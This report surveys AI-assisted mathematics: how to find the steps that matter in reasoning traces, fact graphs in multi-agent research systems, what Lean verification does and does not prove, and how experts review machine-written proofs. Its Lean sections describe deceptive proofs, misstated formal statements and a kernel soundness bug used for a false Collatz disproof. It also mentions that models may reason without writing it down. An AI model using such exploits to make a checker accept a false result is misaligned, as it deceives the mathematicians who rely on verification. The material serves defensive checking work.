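In *Thought Anchors*, sentences that make a plan, express doubt or backtrack had the highest counterfactual importance. Recalled facts mattered less, and so did calculations, though they made up a third of all sentences. A second model showed the same pattern. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, makes calculations look most important. It also misses sentence 13 in the binary problem, because at that point the model has chosen the better route but has not yet done the work.

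Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step by its advantage, the change it makes to the probability of a chosen outcome:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

*V*(*s*) is the probability of the outcome before the step, and *Q*(*s*,*a*) is its probability after the step. The outcome is usually the answer the trace reached, right or wrong. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the advantage shows whether the step made the outcome more or less likely, and shifts between irrelevant answers don't inflate it. Du and colleagues collected 1,800 responses from each of three Qwen models, treated each paragraph as a step, and generated 50 continuations at every step. They call a step consequential if they can be 95% sure it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In the smallest model, with "thinking" mode off, only about 2% of steps qualified.

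Among the correct responses from that model, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks were the most likely to be consequential. With thinking turned on, the most likely were calculations and expressions of uncertainty. In wrong responses, it was the statement of the final answer, which suggests that the model may often have made up the answer at the end. The two studies therefore agree about doubt and backtracking but not about calculation. Their agreement deserves more weight than their disagreement because they used different models, units and measures.

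Many traces have no turning point. The share of responses with a good chance of success throughout rose from 24% to 61% with thinking, and Du and colleagues conclude that these problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". That conclusion is too strong, because a high starting probability shows only that the model's reasoning reliably reaches the answer, and the model may still need that reasoning.

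### Whether a reader can pick out these steps

Du and colleagues open with two sentences from the same geometry trace. The first begins "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and had no effect on the probability of the final answer. The second, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", led to the discovery of a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%. The second sentence is more specific about where the error might be, but a reader going through hundreds of such doubts would have little reason to stop at it.

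To test this more broadly, Du and colleagues asked language models to rate every step from the text alone. Even the best model scored only a ninth of what the noise in the measurements allowed. They then trained models for the task and checked the 0.5% of steps that each ranked highest. In wrong responses, 55% to 60% of those steps were consequential, which is about as good as the noise permits. In correct responses, only 8% to 16% were, though the noise would have allowed 72%. So the trained models are reasonably good at finding where a trace went wrong but poor at finding where it went right, which is what someone looking for a new idea wants to know.

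A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, may be a better guide to which steps matter than the text itself. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) calls a step important if removing it stops the model from reaching the right answer. It compares Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reads the text, with a small classifier that reads the model's activations. On equal numbers of important and removable steps, where guessing gives 50%, Gemini was right at most about 60% of the time and the classifier at least 80%.

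In a second experiment, they removed as many steps as they could while the model still answered correctly. Removing steps in an order based on the activations left 18% to 31% of them, depending on the model and the problems. A random order left 22% to 33%, and Gemini's order left 31% to 43%. Gemini did worse than random in all ten comparisons.

The classifier had an advantage because its training labels came from the method based on the model's internals, so Nikankin and colleagues also ran a control with other labels. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) cites contrary evidence from Karvonen and colleagues, who found that activation-based tools add nothing beyond the text of the trace for predicting how a model would behave under changed conditions.

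People have also done poorly at this. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave 80 graduates 50 questions each about a model's reasoning traces on simple arithmetic problems. For each question, participants saw a marked sentence and four earlier ones, and had to pick the one whose deletion would have made the model write something different in place of the marked sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In one question, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step".

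The models solved all of these problems easily, so a deletion may only have changed the order in which they wrote things down. People's failure to predict such changes is weak evidence about whether they could spot the idea that rescues a failing search.

None of these studies had a mathematician read a research trace. An expert who knows the finished proof can work backwards from it, which helps to find the step that matters to the argument. Shankar presumably did this when he singled out the "Suppose optimistically that" paragraph in the unit distance trace. Only resampling could show whether that paragraph also changed the odds of success.

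### Why resampling doesn't reach the largest results

Cost is the first obstacle. Bachmann and colleagues estimate the number of tokens needed as

$$T_{\text{total}} \approx \frac{N K T}{2}$$

for *N* continuations at each of *K* points in a trace of *T* tokens. (The 2 is there because a continuation has, on average, only half of the trace left to write.) The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 4,208 tokens. With 100 continuations at each of 144 sentences, analysing one of them takes about 30 million tokens, some 7,200 times the length of the trace.

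This is much harder when success is rare. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a certain step doubles its chances. A hundred continuations with the step and a hundred without it would most likely produce no successes at all. Detecting the difference reliably would take more than 20,000 in each group. But the test might be feasible for the unit distance problem, because OpenAI's model solves it about half the time with the largest budget. OpenAI would have to run the test, since it has the model and the original trace, and continuations from an abridged trace can't be expected to behave the same way.

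Almost no one could afford to rerun the Navier–Stokes search. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put its cost in the "millions of dollars". Restarting it 100 times from the halfway point would take about 6.5 trillion tokens, or $325 million at the public price that Willison used, and would test only one moment in the search. Each restart would also require restoring the state of thousands of agents at once. A cheaper experiment would restart one group of agents and count how often the key idea appears within the next hour, without waiting for a proof.

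Another limit is that most of these experiments use school and competition mathematics, where each answer is a number that a program can compare with the right one. Proofs can't be checked this way, because two proofs of the same theorem can differ in every line, so resampling a research trace would need a reliable way to decide which continuations had succeeded.

Finally, models may do some of their reasoning without writing it down. If a model settles on an idea internally, resampling will credit the first sentence that commits it to the idea. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that training rewards traces that lead to correct answers, whether or not the traces are valid derivations of those answers. Still, the text usually contributes to the answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) measured how likely models were to give their final answer after seeing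 only part of their own trace. For nearly all the models, the probability rose as they saw more.

Du and colleagues found a case where the written reasoning mattered much less. They gave a small model moral judgement questions, with and without a hint about the answer. At least one consequential step appeared in 58% of responses without the hint, but in only 15% with it. The model still wrote out its reasoning when given the hint, but the prompt had already largely fixed the outcome.

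### Tracing back from the result

A second method, which needs no new runs, traces the result back to what it depends on, as readers can do with the dependency graph for Fermat's Last Theorem. In *KisMATH*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) did this automatically for 1,671 solutions to mathematics problems, partly because they thought resampling in such fine detail would take too much computation. Their program collects every formula in a solution, then starts from the answer and links it to earlier formulas that share a part with it.

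One problem asks for the smallest value of $a^4+b^8$ when $ab^2=5$. The chain leads back from the answer, 50, to 25 + 25, then *x* = 25, $x^2=625$, $5^4=625$, and finally the 5 in the question. This method works because the steps are short and full of formulas. It can link unrelated steps if the same number appears in both by coincidence, and it can't detect a dependency that the model expressed only in words.

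Recording the dependencies as the work proceeds is more reliable. *Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system built around this idea. A main agent plans the work and assigns it to worker agents, usually three to nine. A worker proposes a mathematical statement with a proof and lists the earlier facts that the proof uses. A separate verifier checks the proof. If the proof passes, the statement joins a shared dependency graph, called the fact graph, where every worker can build on it.

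In the largest run, seven workers spent about five days on a problem about matroids, structures that generalise the idea of linear independence. They produced 3,157 verified facts. Tracing back from the final theorem leaves 664, in chains up to 54 facts deep. The proportion varied a great deal across the four runs for which Liu and colleagues give both numbers:

| Problem | Verified facts | Facts the theorem rests on | Share |
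|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent classes of matroids | 3,157 | 664 | 21% |
| Index theorem for threefold foliations | 784 | 77 | 10% |
| Weighted homogeneity of singularities | 687 | about 10 | about 1% |
| Growth of the Matryoshka numbers | 100 | 37 | 37% |

A reader who wants to understand the weighted homogeneity proof can therefore ignore almost everything the workers established. But the graph doesn't rank the facts that remain. A routine lemma and the central idea can each have one line leading to the theorem, so a mathematician still has to look for the idea among the 664. The graph also doesn't show whether a fact was indispensable. In the matroid run, the workers derived one of the main bounds by two separate routes, and either might have been enough without the other.

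The result depends on the verifier, because if each of the 664 facts had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be about 0.1%. Danus therefore uses a fresh copy of the verifier for each submission. This copy can read the facts that a proof cites, but it has no memory of how the worker arrived at the proof, and it checks only correctness. The verifier is a language model reading ordinary mathematical prose, not a proof assistant, but Liu and colleagues report that it almost never accepted a flawed proof.

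Most of the errors they found came from mistakes in published papers, which the verifier assumes are correct. In the weighted homogeneity run, a wrong definition in a cited paper spread into the proof until human experts noticed it. The graph then showed exactly which facts to throw out, so Danus revoked 23 and rebuilt the argument from the rest. People checking the matroid manuscript also found a lemma without a valid proof, although the lemma was true and the gap was easy to fill.

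The fact graph contains only what passed, so it leaves out most of what steered the search. Danus keeps plans, promising directions and dead ends in a separate memory, which for the matroid problem lists 636 proof attempts, 151 counterexamples and 25 dead ends. When the main agent writes a summary of the search for a stronger outside model to read, it must classify each stalled line of work as either a failure of the method or evidence that the statement is false. Someone looking for where a search changed course would want this classification, which a finished proof leaves out.

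Two other runs show what a fact graph alone would miss. In one, a human expert asked Danus to find a counterexample to a statement about families of singular varieties. The workers tried both to prove and to refute the statement, and they ended up proving it. The decision to try both made the proof possible, but it isn't a mathematical fact and the theorem doesn't depend on it. In the run on threefold foliations, Danus solved three of five classes of cases and then stalled. It solved the other two after a human expert suggested a set of techniques called the foliated minimal model program. A fact graph would include these techniques because the argument uses them, but it would not show that a person had to suggest them.

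### When groups of agents pool their results

In the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI moved ideas between groups by putting them into prompts. The first transfer came after nearly 100 agents had worked for about 50 hours on an easier problem and shown that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can produce infinite speeds with no outside force. OpenAI's researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the problems they were trying. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium Prize problems and gave those agents the Euler solution as a starting point.

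OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and insights were pooled through Codex only later. Partway through, OpenAI also replaced the model with a version that had trained for longer. Any of these interventions may have been decisive for the search. Two of them, the choice of problem and the change of model, were human decisions that no agent's trace would explain.

Pooling probably helped, since it let a group use a discovery without repeating the work behind it, and keeping the groups apart at first reduced the risk that they would all pursue the same idea. But pooling also breaks the record of where an idea arose. Suppose group A finds a useful way to rescale the equations and group B finds an estimate that controls the error. Codex puts both into one paragraph of group C's prompt, and group C uses them to complete a proof. Both ideas appear at the start of C's messages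 with no history, so tracing back from the proof stops at the prompt. Resampling C's work would show that the prompt mattered, but not who first had either idea or which failed attempts led to it. If group D had found the same estimate independently, the paragraph might hide that too.

The original messages could still settle these questions if each item in a summary cited the messages it came from. Danus does something like this for its facts, and it also stores the prompt and reply whenever the main agent consults the stronger outside model. OpenAI's account doesn't identify which insights Codex passed on or which groups produced them. This omission matters beyond OpenAI because Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes method resembled one that two outside mathematicians had been using, and the finished proof cannot show how the agents arrived at the method.

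## What a computer-checked proof establishes

"Checked in Lean" means only that Lean's kernel has confirmed that a particular formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. People still have to make sure that the check was genuine and that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. In 2026, making sure of the statement has caused more trouble than making sure of the check.

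### What the kernel does

In Lean, every statement is a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, the proof that two even numbers *m* and *n* have an even sum is a function. It takes a number *a* with *m* = 2*a* and a number *b* with *n* = 2*b*, and returns *a* + *b* together with a proof that *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b*). The kernel works out the function's type and compares it with the statement.

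People and AI systems rarely write such objects directly. Instead, they write tactics, which are short commands that Lean expands into the full object. A tactic can contain mistakes without doing harm, because the kernel still has to accept the object it produces. In their MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) consider this division between a small trusted kernel and untrusted proofs a natural fit for AI.

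Most mathematics in Lean relies on three axioms beyond the built-in rules. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection.

### Four questions about AI-written code

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out how to read claims of this kind in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He wants people to ask four questions about any collection of Lean code, particularly if an AI system wrote it:

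1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

His example for the first question is a two-line attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, which in ordinary notation reads:

$$\text{for all } a,b,c,n\in\mathbb{N},\quad n\ge 3 \implies a^n+b^n\ne c^n$$

This statement is false, although it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0 and *n* is 3, both sides are 0. Lean still compiles the statement because a statement can compile without being proved. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive fixes it.

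This mistake would soon come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built one from Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that two primes add up to the target with the requirement that their sum minus the target equals 0. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy it for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels he ran accepted the proof, although 3 + 3 equals only one of the 999,998 targets he tested.

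### What each safeguard catches

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are built to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. So far this is a precaution. Breitner (2026), who helps build Lean's checkers, says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

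Compiling the whole project catches broken proofs, but it can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his machine, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. He ran out of memory almost immediately. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it. A successful build means little if it skips the file that contains the main theorem, so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks authors to check that the build includes that file.

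The next thing to look for is a placeholder. An author can write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean will treat the goal as closed. In overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, `sorry` stands in for the proof that 2 = 2 until the real one is written. Searching the source for `sorry` finds gaps that an author meant to fill later, but it won't find every gap, because code can produce the same effect without containing the word.

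The axiom list is harder to evade. The command `#print axioms` shows every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. A placeholder anywhere in the chain appears as `sorryAx`, and a difficult lemma declared as an axiom appears on the list too. The command should be run on the theorem itself, rather than relying on a check of the whole project. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a test of 26 Lean files on a website that AI systems write, in which Lean's project-wide check named all three standard axioms even for a project whose only theorem used none, because it also counted Lean's own basic library. The list can also change without any change to the mathematics. Eight of the site's theorems gained an axiom under a new release of Lean, which had found a different proof of a routine fact.

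Kernel replay guards against code that interferes with the first check. Tactics are programs that run alongside the kernel during a build, and a malicious one can turn off checking or add a theorem that the kernel has not checked. A replay uses the kernel to recheck every declaration (each definition, lemma and theorem) in the compiled files, without running the tactics. The original build is still a risk, because the Lean documentation warns that building a determined attacker's code can compromise the whole computer and make later checks on it unreliable. People checking an important proof therefore also export it as plain data and check the data on a different machine.

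Checking a proof with independent kernels guards against mistakes in the official one. Different people write these kernels, often in different programming languages, so they are less likely to share a mistake that lets a false proof through.

Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* shows what each of these safeguards catches, using one honest file and six deceptive ones, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. All seven compile. The axiom list exposes two of the deceptive files, and replay exposes a third. The other three change the meaning of a symbol or a definition. They pass every kernel, including a separate one written in Rust, so only someone who reads the definitions will notice the change.

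A comparator automates most of that reading. Someone other than the proof's author writes a challenge file, which contains the intended statement with a `sorry` in place of its proof. The standard tool, Comparator, is available through Reservoir. Its settings file lists the challenge, the submitted solution, the theorems to match and the axioms allowed. Comparator checks that the solution proves the same statement with the same underlying definitions, then passes it to the kernel. If a million-line library has redefined "prime", the two statements won't match. A person then has to read only the challenge and the library it uses. Comparator can't detect an error in the challenge itself, such as the one in the Goldbach example.

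### The kernel bug of summer 2026

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1.) The code contained no placeholders. Lean's kernel and nanoda, the main independent kernel, both accepted the proof, but it was worthless because it relied on a bug.

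De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the bug to the kernel's handling of nested types. Lean users define many types by listing the ways to build their members. A type is nested if its definition places it inside another type, as when a tree is defined as a node with a list of smaller trees. For this example, the kernel generates an auxiliary type that combines the tree and the list. If the containing type had a parameter that none of its contents mentioned, the parameter vanished from the auxiliary type before the kernel had checked it. An author could supply a nonsensical expression as that parameter and use it to derive `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

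Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the bug, because Lean's front end also checks those expressions. The author had to use a program to pass the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura rejects the suggestion that Lean should forbid such programs, since an attacker could also edit the compiled files or the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers proposed a fix within an hour, and new releases followed. A later change made the kernel check that such parameters behave as parameters. OpenAI's Daniel Selsam also helped the Lean team use an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search for similar problems. The system found several other programming mistakes in the kernel, and the developers have fixed them all.

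Nanoda had missed the false proof for a different reason. It did check the spot that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug in an older version made it accept the expression that the proof put there. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

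Paulson (2026), who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers in *Why is it all in the kernel?* He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and compared the extra checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that breaks down along with the first. De Moura replied, in effect, that the false proof needed two separate bugs, and that nanoda caught all the other kernel mistakes that the AI search turned up. This only partly answers Paulson's point, because people were deliberately looking for bugs and no false theorem was in circulation.

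The Collatz case shows why you can't simply multiply the kernels' chances of failure. If two kernels each miss one bad proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in a million should get past both. But someone building a bad proof can aim for the place where both are weak. Kernels can also share mistakes. A third kernel, lean4lean, had inherited Lean's bug because its developers had copied that part of the design.

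The Lean team's longer-term answer is to prove that a checker is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote under Breitner's close supervision. The accompanying proof interprets each Lean type as a set and the objects of that type as the set's members. `False` becomes the empty set, so a proof of `False` would have to be a member of the empty set, which has no members. Con-leche therefore can't accept a contradiction, as long as set theory itself is consistent.

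That proof covers con-leche's checking method, but the compiler that turns the code into a working program could still contain a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same method. The compilers for the two languages are unlikely to have the same bug. The argument is slightly circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. For this to matter, a kernel bug would have to have let a false proof through by accident, which is much less likely than someone exploiting such a bug deliberately.

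### Whether it is the right statement

Buzzard says a mathematician who knows Lean can usually answer his first question easily. The question gets much harder when the statement uses objects Mathlib doesn't yet define.

The classification of finite simple groups is an example. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, and the theorem lists them all, as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof whose final statement takes about five lines, but the file containing those lines draws on more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of the library lines are definitions that determine what the theorem means, including the definitions of most of the sporadic groups. When Buzzard wrote the Xena Project post, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions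 carefully.

He thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against errors that leave a group off the list. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, mistakenly described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and could have no valid proof. But the proof would not reveal a definition that includes too much. If one of the infinite families accidentally included every finite simple group, the statement would be true and almost trivial to prove. Anyone who reads the 5,600 lines should therefore look hardest for definitions that are too broad.

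Even this evidence is missing for unsolved problems. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open question in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. Until somebody proves or refutes the conjecture, the only ways to test those definitions are to read them and to prove simple facts about them.

OpenAI's October release of mathematics papers included 290 theorems with Lean code, and Buzzard reports that for around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, without restriction on dimension or the kind of number system. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive result in itself, but it isn't the conjecture. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on the social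 network Mastodon, believes the same is true of the document on the homotopy hypothesis.

OpenAI never claimed that this code proved the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formal versions were unfinished. But a reader who sees a paper alongside a file of accepted Lean code will assume that the code proves the paper's theorems. The website with 26 Lean files had a similar but smaller problem. Six kernels accepted every file, yet Artificial Wasteland had to correct thirteen sentences on its pages that overstated what the files proved.

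One test is to translate the formal statement back into English. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) did this for thirteen results in geometric analysis. One model translated the Lean statement into literal mathematical English, with instructions to keep any errors. A second model compared this translation with the original and listed the differences, such as a missing condition or a changed conclusion.

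The instruction not to repair the statement matters because a model that recognised Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem might write "positive whole numbers", as the theorem is usually stated, and so hide the error. A literal translation would allow zero, and the second model could detect the difference.

The test found two real errors in earlier drafts. One statement left out a rescaling between two sets of coordinates, which would have made one of its conditions impossible to satisfy, so the theorem would have been true but applied to nothing. Another statement omitted a clause saying that an object was not "integral". After corrections, the second model judged all thirteen statements faithful.

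Even so, two of the thirteen did not solve the intended problems. In one, the question as Khaitan and colleagues wrote it allowed a quantity *a* to be zero, in which case the equation imposed no real condition. The other question left out a technical requirement. In both cases the Lean statement matched the written question, but the question was wrong. Translating back can show only that the Lean and English versions agree, so an expert still has to judge whether the English version is the problem people care about.

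Khaitan and colleagues also point out the need to check a theorem's hypotheses, which don't appear on the axiom list. Mathlib lacks much of the theory that their harder results need, so some of their theorems include the missing facts as hypotheses. Suppose someone can prove *B* only by using an unproved lemma *A*. If they declare *A* as an axiom, it appears on the list. If they instead prove "if *A*, then *B*", the theorem is correct and the list shows only the three standard axioms, so anyone who looks only at the list would mistake a conditional theorem for an unconditional one. Khaitan and colleagues label these hypotheses clearly, and their counterexamples don't need any.

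### The check of the Riemann hypothesis

When Alpöge released his 17-million-line proof on 20 November, the most important part of the statement was already old. The Riemann zeta function, *ζ*(*s*), is a function of a complex number *s* that encodes the prime numbers. Mathlib's version of the hypothesis amounts to this:

$$\text{if } \zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\ \text{ and }\ s\ne 1,\quad\text{then } \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

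In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described this statement more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. They also used the same definitions to prove known theorems, including Dirichlet's theorem that there are infinitely many primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ... A wrong definition of the zeta function would probably have caused problems in those proofs.

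Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains what each condition in the statement does. The first excludes the negative even numbers, where the zeta function is known to be zero. Without it, *s* = −2 would be a counterexample. The second excludes *s* = 1, where the zeta function has no value. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and the construction happens to give about −0.977 there. Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis didn't exclude this point, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg drew attention to the omission. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that version would have been trivially false. Because it isn't 0, the statements with and without the condition are equivalent, and this can be proved in Lean.

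Alpöge's release proves five theorems. The first is Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis, and the second is the same claim in slightly different notation. The other three extend it to Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that give different weights to different whole numbers. These three statements came with the release, so nobody had vetted them beforehand. Two of them apply only where the real part of *s* is strictly between 0 and 1. They would be false if they included the line where the real part is 0, because some Dirichlet *L*-functions have zeros there. For example, leaving out the even terms of the zeta function multiplies it by $1-2^{-s}$, which is zero at $s=2\pi i k/\log 2$ for every whole number *k*.

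The statements are about twenty lines long, and a number theorist who knows Lean can read them in an afternoon. Computers checked the rest. Sutherland (2026) published results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day of the release, and Rubinstein finished a separate set of checks the next day.

| Check | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Full compilation | all 175,187 modules (files), no errors | Rubinstein, Sutherland |
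| Axioms behind the five theorems | the three standard ones only | Rubinstein, Sutherland |
| Comparison with the official Mathlib | 8,322 files identical, byte for byte | Sutherland |
| Replay through Lean's kernel | all 175,187 modules accepted | Rubinstein, Sutherland |
| Nanoda | 1,484,729 declarations, no errors | Rubinstein |
| Con-leche | full proof accepted in just over three minutes | Sutherland |
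| Lean4lean | all modules accepted, five after a higher time limit | Sutherland |
| Match with the challenge file | all five theorems | Sutherland |

The final theorem uses the name `RiemannHypothesis`, which an altered copy of Mathlib could have given to an easier statement. The comparison with Mathlib rules this out. So does the match with the challenge file, because that file imports only Mathlib.

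The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest release of Lean could not process the proof, because it contained a kind of type that they didn't support. This was different from rejecting it, and a newer version of con-leche accepted everything. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, so Anthropic's software helped to test a proof that Anthropic's model had found. Others can check the results without trusting that software, because the logs, the exported proof and the instructions are public. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported file.

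In their joint statement of 21 November, the communities answered each of Buzzard's four questions. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement. The code compiled. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's. Several kernels had accepted an exported copy, which hidden code in the original files could not affect. On this basis the communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

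They did so before all the runs had finished. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that on the morning of 22 November, Lean's default kernel was still checking the full export, and the official Comparator run that Buzzard was waiting for was also still going. The unfinished runs would have added little, because the same kernel had already accepted every module separately and other kernels had accepted the whole export. Comparator has since passed the shortened version of the proof with all six kernels.

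These checks apply only to what the five theorems cover. Mathematicians often use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about much larger families of functions, but Maier notes that the release proves it only for Dirichlet *L*-functions.

### The new idea and the written argument

None of these checks identifies what is new. According to Maier, Alpöge's archive contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Outsiders first learned about the main idea from a four-page note that Alpöge published with the code. In the note, Alpöge credits Claude with a way to imitate Stepanov's method, which had been used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Stepanov used polynomials with zeros of very high multiplicity, a notion that has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. Claude replaced this notion with a long chain of "theta lifts", which transfer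 functions from one symmetry group to another.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, thinks that a computer-checked proof lacks something even for readers who care only about truth. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says he believes theorems verified in Lean but considers this basically an appeal to authority. He describes a proof as a dialogue in which a sceptic resists every step until compelled to accept it. Lean can check each step in the sceptic's place, but a mathematician who does so personally also gains better intuitions. Friedman's argument is stronger as a point about understanding than about truth. Mathematicians have always trusted theorems they haven't checked themselves, and in a case like the Riemann proof, the grounds for trust are unusually good and anyone with a large enough computer can check them.

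The other open question is whether a paper gives the same argument as the Lean code that comes with it. Suppose a paper claims that $n^2+n$ is always even "because $n^2$ and $n$ are both even". The theorem is true, but the reason is wrong whenever $n$ is odd. An AI system asked to formalise the paper could instead prove the theorem by writing $n^2+n$ as $n(n+1)$ and using the fact that one of two consecutive integers must be even. Lean would accept this proof, but the paper would still contain the mistake.

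*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that one of the year's best-known results has a mismatch of this kind, because OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written one. It distinguishes two tasks that people often confuse. In the first, someone fixes a faithful statement of the theorem, and the AI system may find any Lean proof that works. In the second, the system must translate the whole text, including each definition and step of the argument, without changing its meaning. Only success at the second task would verify the written proof.

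They also give a theoretical reason to expect such failures. Mathematical prose is often ambiguous, and they prove that resolving the ambiguities correctly in every possible text is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no computer can solve. Because that result concerns all texts at once, a careful person or model can still translate a particular paper correctly, just as programmers can show that a particular program will finish despite the halting problem.

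The finding about Navier–Stokes does not cast doubt on the theorem, because any valid Lean proof of a faithful statement establishes it. But a mathematician who wants to use an intermediate estimate from the paper's written argument can't assume that Lean has checked it. They would need to find the same estimate in the formal code or prove it again.

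## How experts review machine-assisted proofs

Many of the proofs AI systems produced in 2026 have no formal version, so the only way to judge them is to read them. Mathematics journals already have a system for this. An editor sends a new paper to one or more referees, specialists who usually work unpaid and anonymously. They advise the editor on whether the theorem is correct, is new, and is interesting enough for the journal, and whether other mathematicians can follow the paper.

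Checking correctness usually takes the longest, but few referees check every line with equal care. They begin with the statement, try it on examples they know well, and then look for the step where the argument overcomes the obstacle that stopped earlier attempts. In his essay for Proofs and Prompts, Friedman recalls describing a problem to a well-known mathematician, who saw within one conversation which hypotheses it would need. Friedman and his adviser had taken several months to work this out. Someone with such intuition can often tell that a theorem is false before reading the proof, or guess which lemma contains the error.

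### What changes when a machine wrote the paper

Reading selectively is safe only if the referee can guess where the mistakes are likely to be. A human author's writing helps with this, because someone who has written a clear, well-organised 60-page proof has normally worked on it for months and found most of the serious errors along the way. Good prose no longer shows that anyone took care, because a language model can write just as smoothly about a false lemma.

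Referees also know where people tend to make mistakes, so they look hard at long calculations, cases the author calls "similar", and anything that begins with "clearly". A model's errors may be elsewhere, such as in a routine sentence that cites a real theorem but drops one of its conditions. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), Antonio and Pablo Acuaviva, who checked a series of AI-generated proofs about Banach spaces (infinite-dimensional spaces in which vectors have lengths), list four steps for checking a proof. These are reading it, verifying the hypotheses of every cited result, comparing the claim with the problem as originally posed, and rewriting the argument. A referee who trusts the author might skip the second and third steps.

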